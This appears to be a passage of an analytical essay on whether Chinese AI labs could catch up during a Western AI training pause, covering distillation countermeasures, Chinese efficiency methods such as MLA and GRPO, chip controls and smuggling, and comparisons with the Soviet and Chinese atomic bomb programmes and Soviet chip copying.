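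A cut of that size still leaves a lot of text. After a 90% cut, Alibaba's 1.6 million exchanges a day would fall to 160,000. If Lambert's assumption about their length holds, Alibaba could then collect as much text as DeepSeek used for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning in one to four days. After a 99% cut, it would have 16,000 exchanges a day, and collecting that much text would take 10 to 40 days. Losing the reasoning traces may hurt more than the drop in volume.

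Anthropic's percentage also covers only the collection it can detect. If a lab switched to buying other customers' transcripts, or to a route Anthropic hasn't found, it would look as if Anthropic had stopped it. Labs that lost access to Claude could also turn to Google's models or to Chinese open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, which may already have been trained partly on Claude's outputs.

The available scores don't clearly show whether Chinese releases slowed afterwards. DeepSeek's strong LiveBench result in October does not look like a slowdown. The wider American lead on the Artificial Analysis index in late November might reflect one, but the change of tests makes it hard to interpret. Labs had also stockpiled months of Claude's answers before August, and a model released in the autumn would have drawn on them.

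The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of how long a real effect would take to show. Suppose the countermeasures cut a follower's total gains from copying by 90% overnight, much more than they could have in reality. The leader keeps gaining 15 ECI points a year, and the follower starts 7.5 points behind.

| Follower's own rate (points a year) | Gap widens in 4 months by | Gap widens in a year by |
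|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 4.4 | 12.2 |

After four months, a follower that depends entirely on copying would be only about two points further behind than one that could progress at half the leader's speed on its own. That difference would be hard to detect, because the 90% range for Kimi K3's score is more than four points wide. After a year the difference would be nearly six points, which might show up in the scores of several new models. Results from the second half of 2027 would therefore be far more informative than anything published by December 2026, provided the countermeasures keep working.

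Restrictions on copying might also change how fast Chinese firms progress on their own, which is what the restrictions would help to measure. The Hindustan Times article suggests that American labs could regret cutting off their rivals, because Chinese firms would have to reach the frontier on their own. If that happens, the gap between American and Chinese models would widen at first, then stop widening as Chinese firms' own rate of progress rose.

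ByteDance could serve as a rough control group because its Seed team was not drawing on Claude, so losing access should not have slowed it. If Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek lost ground to Seed over the next year, the countermeasures would be a likely cause. However, ByteDance is only one company, and it reorganised its research in August and is reportedly pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. All of these labs would also still learn what is possible from new American models, as they did throughout these episodes. A long enough pause would end that too.

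## What Chinese labs develop themselves, and the limit set by chips

American companies haven't restricted copying for long enough to show how fast Chinese labs would improve without it. The methods Chinese labs have invented and published provide a longer record of what they can do themselves. Most of these methods save compute, which Chinese labs lack now and would still lack during a pause.

### Storing less and comparing less

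A language model chooses its next token using a process called attention, which weighs the relevance of each earlier token. For each of those tokens, the model stores a key, used to calculate relevance, and a value, which holds the content. Both are lists of numbers. Storing them avoids recalculating them at every step, but in a long conversation they can fill a chip's memory.

Models run many attention "heads" side by side, each with its own keys and values. If a layer has $n_h$ heads and each key and value is a list of $d_h$ numbers, the layer stores $2 n_h d_h$ numbers per token. Google researchers had already cut this by making heads share keys and values, but their versions performed worse than standard attention, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

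DeepSeek introduced a different solution, multi-head latent attention (MLA), in its V2 model in 2024. MLA compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list $c_t$ and rebuilds them when the model needs them:

$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}\, h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K\, c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V\, c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal description of token $t$, and the $W$s are tables of numbers learned in training. The usual way of marking a token's position doesn't work on compressed keys, so DeepSeek added a second short key, shared by all the heads, for position.

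In a model with 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, standard attention stores 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. If MLA compresses these to 512 and adds a position key of 64, it stores 576, about 57 times fewer. According to the review, MLA also performs better than standard attention, but DeepSeek claims only comparable performance in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2.

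DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces computing as well as memory. Standard attention makes about $n^2/2$ comparisons between tokens for a text of $n$ tokens. For each token, the sparse version uses a quicker test to pick a limited number $k$ of earlier tokens, then makes the full comparison only with those. For 100,000 tokens and $k = 2{,}000$, this cuts full comparisons from 5 billion to 200 million. The real saving is smaller, because the quicker test still covers every earlier token. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that other Chinese labs, including Zhipu AI, had adopted the method. He also described an alternative from Moonshot that combines attention with a less compute-intensive "linear" form and handles texts of up to a million tokens.

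### Cheaper reinforcement learning

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the DeepSeek method that matters most for reasoning. To learn from an attempt, a model needs to know whether the attempt went better than expected. An older method from OpenAI trains a second network to estimate what to expect, and that network can be as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same question several times, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt $i$ according to how its reward $r_i$ compares with the group's:

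$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of a model's 16 attempts at a question are right, each right one counts as +1.7 and each wrong one as −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, the model that learned to reason without worked examples. Mistral, a French company, used a modified version for its first reasoning model.

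### Whether these methods extend the frontier

All of these methods lower costs, but none opened a new direction as reasoning models did. Anson Ho at Epoch AI sees MLA and GRPO as signs of great research taste, but he points out that the most notable advances, such as modern language models, the laws that relate their performance to scale, and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. He expects labs with little compute to find new methods more slowly than labs with more, because testing an idea at scale takes chips. The smaller labs' main advantage is that they can gamble on risky designs, since a failed training run costs them less.

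Using compute more efficiently can also help a lab extend the frontier. A lab that halves the compute needed for each reinforcement learning attempt can run twice as many attempts on the same chips, and more attempts usually make a better model. To save compute, Chinese labs rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Moonshot also built Kimi K2 Thinking to run with 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones, although Chan notes that very low precision can make models worse.

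Ho's main objection is that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rival. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them too, and a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. This explains well why Chinese inventions have not put Chinese models ahead. It applies much less to a pause, because a lab that has stopped training gains nothing from a more efficient way to train. Chinese labs could then use every saving they found to catch up with a frontier that was no longer moving. Their inventions would therefore narrow the gap more during a pause than they do today.

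### From Llama to Qwen

In November 2023 an eight-month-old Chinese start-up, 01.AI, reached the top of a ranking of open models. Some of the technology in its system came from Llama, Meta's open model. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said that most AI companies had built on Llama in the same way, and that his company had trained its model from scratch with its own data and algorithms. If so, 01.AI borrowed only Meta's design, which saves much less money than borrowing the trained parameters too.

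More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times at the time that China was at least a year behind. The article, carried by The Straits Times, reported that Chinese companies were relying "almost entirely" on American systems. Jenny Xiao, who co-wrote the comparison of China to a cyclist in a slipstream, said that models Chinese companies built from scratch were not very good.

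The reliance on American open weights has since largely reversed. According to Chan, Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Llama in popularity, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on it. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, citing the ATOM report on open models. Developers choose a base model for its price, licence and range of sizes as well as its ability, so the most popular one can still be well short of the frontier.

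American labs have also begun to train on Chinese models' output. According to Sequoia, the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began supervised fine-tuning with data generated by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to use their models this way, so Kimi K2.5 was the strongest model Thinking Machines could legally use for this purpose, or close to it. Sequoia invests in technology companies and wants American labs to sell training rights to American firms, so it has a reason to stress American dependence on Chinese models.

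Some Western developers train on Chinese open models, which only partly reverses the usual direction of copying. If those models owe some of their skill to Claude and GPT, the Western developers are indirectly getting American capabilities back. Sequoia credits Chinese labs with strong pre-training and world-class researchers, and thinks distillation mostly shortens the expensive final work of bringing a good base model near the frontier.

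American labs that hoped to catch up after a pause by copying Chinese models would need those models to stay available. Anthropic believes Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they have announced no policy.

### Researchers

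Chan told Congress that as many as half of the researchers represented at leading conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022 were Chinese, but that share doesn't show how many of them work in China. Ho writes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and he thinks pay is part of the reason. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs.

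Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, interned at Google Brain and Meta, and turned down a job at Apple to return to China, as Elly Rostoum writes for CEPA, a think tank. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and reportedly made a deliberate effort to hire researchers trained in China. DeepSeek is therefore better evidence than Moonshot that China can produce leading AI teams without American universities.

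Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to distillation, but its *2028* (2026) says that Chinese labs have "world-class" talent and that compute limits them. The company wants tighter chip controls, so it has a reason to stress compute, but it has no obvious reason to praise its rivals' staff. Chinese labs would keep these researchers during a Western pause, and might gain more if it lasted for years, because some Chinese researchers in America would probably rather go home and train new models than stay and wait.

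### Training data written by experts

Data is a more serious weakness, which copying currently hides. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor millions of dollars for expert-written examples. The newsletter Interconnected, reporting on a 2026 visit to most of China's leading labs, found no equivalent companies in China. A researcher at one lab said his team had tried Chinese data vendors and given up because the quality was poor and nobody could guarantee it.

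An unnamed former ByteDance researcher, cited by Anthropic, said that Chinese labs distil other models to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. If this is right, a lab with no model to distil from would have to start paying for its own pipelines, above all in fields where only an expert can judge the answers.

Interconnected predicts that the market will end the shortage, because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. That seems right for a pause of several years. In a six-month pause, Chinese labs would have little time to find and train the experts, and the shortage could hold them back for most of the pause.

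### Why compute would still bind

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but this comparison slightly overstates the American lead because those two are small companies. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures.

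Chinese labs can reuse and share papers, weights and collected model answers at almost no cost, but a chip can do only one job at a time. To go beyond the frontier during a pause, they would have to run the kind of large experiments whose results they now get from American labs. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply what compute can do but don't replace it, and that finding them also takes compute.

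The final training runs are surprisingly small. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, estimates in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips for two to three months to train Kimi K3. The plausible range is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. At his central estimate, the cluster would cost at most about $200 million. Chip controls are unlikely to stop a determined company from getting a few thousand chips, but they can limit how many ideas it tests before the final run. In a pause, that testing would become a follower's main expense.

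A rough calculation shows how long this limit might last. Parrack's estimate, which supports his case for a slowdown, is that America has about nine times China's AI compute. Suppose that Chinese labs begin the pause with methods as good as American ones, that their stock of chips grows by a factor $m$ every year, and that their own inventions make each chip $e$ times as productive every year. They match the effort America was making on the day it paused after

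$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln (m \times e)} \text{ years}$$

| Growth in Chinese chips per year | No new efficiency gains | Gains of 1.5 times a year | Gains of 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 times | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 4 times | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

The growth rates are illustrative. Chinese labs would still make some progress before these dates, but more slowly than American labs did. In most rows, a one-year pause would end before China could match the old American effort, but a four-year pause would be long enough in every row. Chip controls affect the first column. If they cut the growth in Chinese chips from fourfold to twofold, the wait doubles for labs that find no new savings, but grows by only about four months for labs whose chips become three times as productive every year. Scarcity could also push Chinese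 labs to find savings faster.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the hardware needed to do as many calculations per second as an NVIDIA H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The low estimate is based on indictments and press investigations, which account for nearly 300,000, and the higher estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

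Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

DePue's evidence comes from the models themselves. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of these numbers survive training. DePue searched for the chip and settings that would reproduce those traces. His method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose makers had disclosed it.

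Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released between April and November 2026 contain traces that match NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which American companies can't export to China without a licence. Traces in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match the older Hopper generation. The traces identify the chip that created a model's starting numbers, which was probably but not certainly the chip that trained it. They don't show where the chip was or whether anybody broke the law.

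### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American law did not prevent until recently. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the rented share of China's total compute at a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to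 AI chips*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. It can also cover chips already installed if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days to get licences.

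ChinaTalk's model implies that, by the end of 2028, every 10% of rented compute the rule blocks sets Chinese labs' compute back by a little over a month. A six-month delay therefore assumes that the rule blocks about half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk stresses that the delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, since Chinese labs can distil.

The rule could easily stop much less than half. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems. ByteDance's short-video apps run on such systems, and ChinaTalk believes the company is the main customer of the largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. The government will judge licence applications case by case and has not said what criteria it will use.

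American policy on chip exports to China has wavered. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, began deciding case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H200. ByteDance and Alibaba later applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and the bureau returned the applications without acting on them. According to ChinaTalk, approval would have added about as much compute as China's whole rented supply.

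### Huawei's output

If controls cut off foreign chips, Chinese labs would depend on domestic ones, chiefly Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Chinese memory production should then improve, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030.

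Other estimates are as low or lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a calculation that Huawei will make 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The US total includes chips from companies other than NVIDIA.

Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Chan. That large share is still a small amount of compute, because export controls had shrunk NVIDIA's legal sales in China. DeepSeek researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

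Domestic chips can nonetheless train large models. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of NVIDIA hardware in it. China struggles to make enough of these chips, but production is rising. According to Chan, Chinese chipmakers aim to increase output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years. He expects controls to slow China in the near term but speed up its chip industry in the long run.

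A government could relax the chip controls while pausing AI training, and it might face pressure to do so. If American labs cut back their largest training runs, chipmakers could have more chips to sell and fewer domestic buyers, unless demand from people using existing models replaced the lost sales. Rented chips would be the easiest to cut off, because a data centre can end a customer's access at any time. Smuggled chips would keep working in China throughout a pause of a few years, though they would fall further behind newer ones.

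## The Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs as comparisons

No Chinese AI lab has yet had to work for years without a leader to learn from, so some writers look to older technologies for evidence. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb to an American design that spies had supplied. China built its first with Soviet help, which stopped four years before the test. Historians have archives and interviews for both cases, so they can describe what the follower copied and estimate how much time the copying saved. The standard counterexample is the Soviet microchip industry, which copied American chips for decades and stayed behind.

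### What the spies supplied

The best-known account of the Soviet project is *Stalin and the Bomb*, by David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, recorded in 2018), he stresses how much Soviet physicists already knew. A group trained in Leningrad began studying nuclear chain reactions in 1939. By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They used a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly in 1940. That paper was also the basis for the secret memorandum that started the British bomb project.

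A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the enemy had planted the information. Stalin approved a small research project a year later, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Holloway thinks the project still employed only about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945.

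The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. He described implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and main dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. He also reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which makes simpler bomb designs fail. Soviet scientists could not have discovered this at the time because they had no plutonium to test.

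Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work. They came to admire his scientific intuition. Soviet physicists mostly learned from the intelligence which approaches would succeed, and they still had to work out why.

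The Soviet government had the British report for nearly four years, but Stalin did not make the bomb his top priority until two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. He told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked.

### Why the 1949 bomb was a copy

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used the design of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told the historian David Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Failure was also dangerous. A story went round that Beria had a list of the punishments each scientist would receive if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Scientists under that pressure would prefer a design known to work, even if they could have produced their own.

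Even with the design, the Soviet project ran two years behind its own schedule. After Hiroshima, according to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov set out to follow the American route, working on both plutonium and enriched uranium. He first promised results for 1947. Problems at the first production reactor shut it down for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Soviet test still came early enough to shock Americans.

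Uranium was an even more basic problem. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. After Germany's defeat, Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. To keep such material out of Soviet hands, the Americans removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy, and bombed a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium.

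The attempt to corner the uranium supply failed within a year or so. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and they found more once they searched seriously. By 1951 the Soviet programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

### How much time the spies saved

Holloway's book estimates that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union would have had its own in 1951 or 1952. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on the project, thought the spies had saved less time. In an interview described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017), he put it at one or two years at most, because the reactors, the plutonium and the conventional explosives all had to be made in the Soviet Union. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs alone saved six months to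 two years.

| Estimate | Time saved | When the Soviet test would have come |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway | about 1.5 to 3.5 years | 1951 or 1952 |
| Flerov | 1 to 2 years at most | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| History Today | 6 months to 2 years | February 1950 to August 1951 |

The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviets. On these estimates, the gap without spies would have been between four and a half and seven and a half years. Saif Khan estimates that the gap for Chinese AI could almost double without distillation, which is proportionally at the top of that range.

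The people who made these claims had reasons to slant them. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers credited their own work for the bomb's success. This incensed the scientists, who published the secret record to show their own achievements. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but said it left them many questions to solve. Frank Close, a biographer of Fuchs, concluded that Fuchs's information was the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*. That can be true even if the information saved the Soviets only a year or two. The first bomb was based on the stolen design, but the Soviets spent most of those four years struggling to make the material that went into it.

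All the estimates also assume that the Soviets, even without spies, would have known from Hiroshima that a bomb worked and how much damage it did. Germany suggests what might happen without that knowledge. Its physicists never saw the British report or did the same calculations, and when some of them heard about Hiroshima on the radio as prisoners in England, their leader, Werner Heisenberg, at first refused to believe it. But Holloway mentions other explanations for the German failure, including a divided scientific community and Heisenberg's lack of eagerness to build a bomb.

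### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of what Soviet scientists could do alone, because they seem to have had no working American design. Fuchs passed on an account of early American ideas in 1948. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem and gave the intelligence only to Zeldovich's. The other included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who proposed alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, used his design and had a yield of about 400 kilotons.

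The Americans had already tested a much more powerful type in November 1952, with a yield of ten megatons. In this type, an atomic explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The Soviets tested their own version in November 1955, with a yield of 1.6 megatons.

Historians have argued about whether the Soviets worked out this second design by analysing fallout from American tests. Holloway says they did not. By his account, they missed the significance of the 1952 test and weren't sure it was thermonuclear. They collected debris from the American tests of 1954 and could see that those had been thermonuclear, but they did not extract the design from it. He relies partly on a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others sent to the Soviet leadership just before the 1955 test. In it, they said they didn't know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought they probably had,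 because the American yields were so large.

The letter seems unlikely to have concealed a theft, because it was written to the country's rulers, who had funded the spying. Still, Holloway doesn't call the design totally independent. The large yields of the 1954 American tests seem to have prompted the work that led to it, and Zeldovich, who shared the credit with Sakharov, had seen what Fuchs sent in 1948.

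The American effort also set the Soviet timetable. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended building a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing about it. President Truman announced that the United States would build one, and the *New York Times* reported it at the start of February 1950. Stalin signed orders for a Soviet hydrogen bomb about three weeks later. Nobody yet knew how to build one, so an announcement of intent was enough to start the Soviet programme.

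Truman's announcement gives both countries roughly the same starting date, so a crude comparison is possible. The Americans tested the more powerful type 33 months after the announcement. The Soviets, working without the American design, took 69 months, about twice as long. The comparison covers a single case and ignores differences in resources and earlier research, but it is the closest thing in this history to a measurement of how fast a follower progresses on its own.

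### What China received before 1960

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs the Chinese programme from Chinese and Russian archives. Soviet help began in the mid-1950s with supposedly peaceful projects, including a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Chinese physicists also worked at a joint institute near Moscow. Mao Zedong intended from the start to use all of this help for weapons.

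In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who needed Mao's political support, went much further and promised equipment for enriching uranium, help with missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. A Soviet delegation arrived in Beijing in June 1958 to explain how to make an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's history of the Chinese programme.

Soviet help had limits. Moscow told each of its specialists to discuss only the part of a 1951 bomb design they had been responsible for, and it refused to share a more advanced design. It also did not pass on its best uranium enrichment technology. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who ran China's weapons research, thought the Soviets intended to stay well ahead by supplying outdated equipment. American labs do something similar when they sell one model and keep a better one for themselves.

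Relations broke down after China shelled an island held by Taiwan in 1958 without warning Moscow. In the same crisis China captured an unexploded American missile and was slow to hand it over to the Soviets, and it arrived without a crucial part of its guidance system. By then the bomb model was in sealed railway wagons. In June 1959 the Soviets wrote that they were holding it back temporarily to avoid wrecking talks on a nuclear test ban. China's own account treats this as the end of the 1957 agreement, according to *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009). By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

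| | Supplied before the specialists left | Left for China to do |
|---|---|---|
| People | 233 experts sent to help with design and construction; about 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering; the main physics institute grown from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 staff | Finish the work without advisers |
| Industry | 9 of 30 promised projects complete; equipment delivered or nearly so for 13 | Complete or restart the rest; 9 projects shut down for lack of equipment |
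| Nuclear material | Research reactor; part of an enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Make the enrichment process work; build a fuel-element plant |
| The bomb | Lectures on a 1951 Soviet design | Design, build and test a device; no model or blueprints |

### What China did afterwards

In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai told his nuclear officials that China would start from the beginning and expected to need eight years. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years later.

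Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, but that the Soviet withdrawal came too late to prevent the test. *China Builds the Bomb*, a 1988 study by John Lewis and Xue Litai, gives China more of the credit. According to Publishers Weekly, the book found that Soviet help was critical in the initial stages but that the Chinese did most of the work without foreign assistance. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* goes further, rejecting Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years and arguing that China did not depend on the aid.

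These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a country can do most of the work itself and still finish sooner thanks to the people and factories it got at the start. The claim of 15 years came from Soviet leaders and scientists who wanted the credit. It implies that without the aid China would have tested a bomb in 1979 at the earliest, which is hard to believe given that China completed the programme without help in about four years. But the opposite claim, that China didn't depend on the aid, is hard to reconcile with the hundredfold growth of a physics institute in two and a half years under Soviet supervision.

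After the Soviet advisers left, Chinese engineers often had to restart projects from the beginning because they had not mastered the key technology. This supports the argument of ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia that a lab using copied data doesn't learn how to make its own. The restarts delayed China's program, but Shen and Xia don't say by how long.

China then tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic test.

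| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb of the more powerful type | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 |

The table makes the followers look faster than they were. The Americans did not decide to build a hydrogen bomb until 1950, about 55 months into their 88-month interval, whereas China wanted one from the start and knew it could be built. China's short interval is still impressive, because it made this second large advance years after the Soviet advisers had left, and the specialists had refused to discuss anything beyond the 1951 atomic design.

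The Soviet and Chinese hydrogen bombs both reproduced something another country had already achieved, so they are weak evidence about whether a follower can pass the leader. The clearest example in this history of a follower doing so is the 50-megaton bomb the Soviets tested in 1961, the largest ever exploded. But it was a bigger version of a known kind of weapon, and the Americans had not been trying to build a bigger one.

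### Copying microchips

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, said in William Blair's *Are Microchips the New Oil?* that he became interested in why the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and rockets but not other kinds of military technology. His explanation begins with a Soviet official who gave his engineers a smuggled Texan chip and, as quoted in *AI Under Heaven*, told them to "copy it. One-for-one, without any deviations." In Miller's view, this doomed the Soviet Union to second place.

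To support the copying, the Soviet government built Zelenograd, a closed city for microelectronics, and the KGB set up a department to steal Western technology. The thefts gave passable results early on, but Soviet industry was not advanced enough to use about half of the stolen military secrets, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*. The CIA also made sure that many of the American chips reaching Zelenograd were faulty, according to Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US in the Chip Cold War*.

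Miller attributes the failure mainly to how fast chips improved. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, so a chip was out of date by the time Soviet engineers could copy it. If copying took five years, the copy had about a sixth as many components as the newest American chips, and it would have stayed at a sixth however well the engineers worked. Copying also got harder as chipmaking came to depend on specialised machines and materials from many separate companies, because there were more things to steal or import. American chipmakers had a huge civilian market to pay for all this, which Soviet chipmakers lacked.

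A 1983 American intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) predicted that the Soviets would fall further behind and keep relying on Western hardware for the rest of the decade. It attributed the lag as much to bad management as to anything else. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, managers had little reason to risk anything new, and design institutes sometimes produced designs that the factories couldn't make.

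Kenneth Flamm, an economist who studies the chip industry, accepts that Soviet chips lagged but doubts part of this story. In a 2024 review of *Chip War*, he points out that Western companies also tried to follow close behind the leader and usually did badly, so the problem wasn't specifically Soviet. He attributes this to learning curves. The cost of making a chip falls as a company makes more of them, which gives the first company to start a lasting advantage.

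He also thinks the Soviet military did better with chips than the civilian record suggests. In the mid-1980s the National Security Agency found keystroke recorders hidden in electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. They dated from the mid-1970s and reportedly contained state-of-the-art chips that impressed the agency's engineers. The CIA, which rated Soviet chips lower, was mostly comparing products on sale. It estimated that the Soviets got enough foreign equipment for their weapons, though at very high cost, and that civilian industry did not get enough.

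Flamm notes that Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips from American ones in the 1980s, and that Taiwan's TSMC now leads the world in making advanced chips. So other followers did overtake the leaders in this industry, even while the frontier was moving fast. Copying exactly, in an economy that gave managers no reason to improve on the copy, may well have kept a country in second place.

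### Fixed and moving targets

Chinese AI today looks more like the Soviet chip industry than the Soviet bomb project, because the frontier keeps moving. A pause would stop the frontier and put a lab copying it in the position of Soviet physicists in 1945, who had a known achievement to reproduce and time to do it. If the chip frontier had stopped in the same way, the Soviet copiers in the example above would have matched the leading American chip after five years. They would then have had no more chips to copy and, if Miller is right about them, little ability to design a better one.

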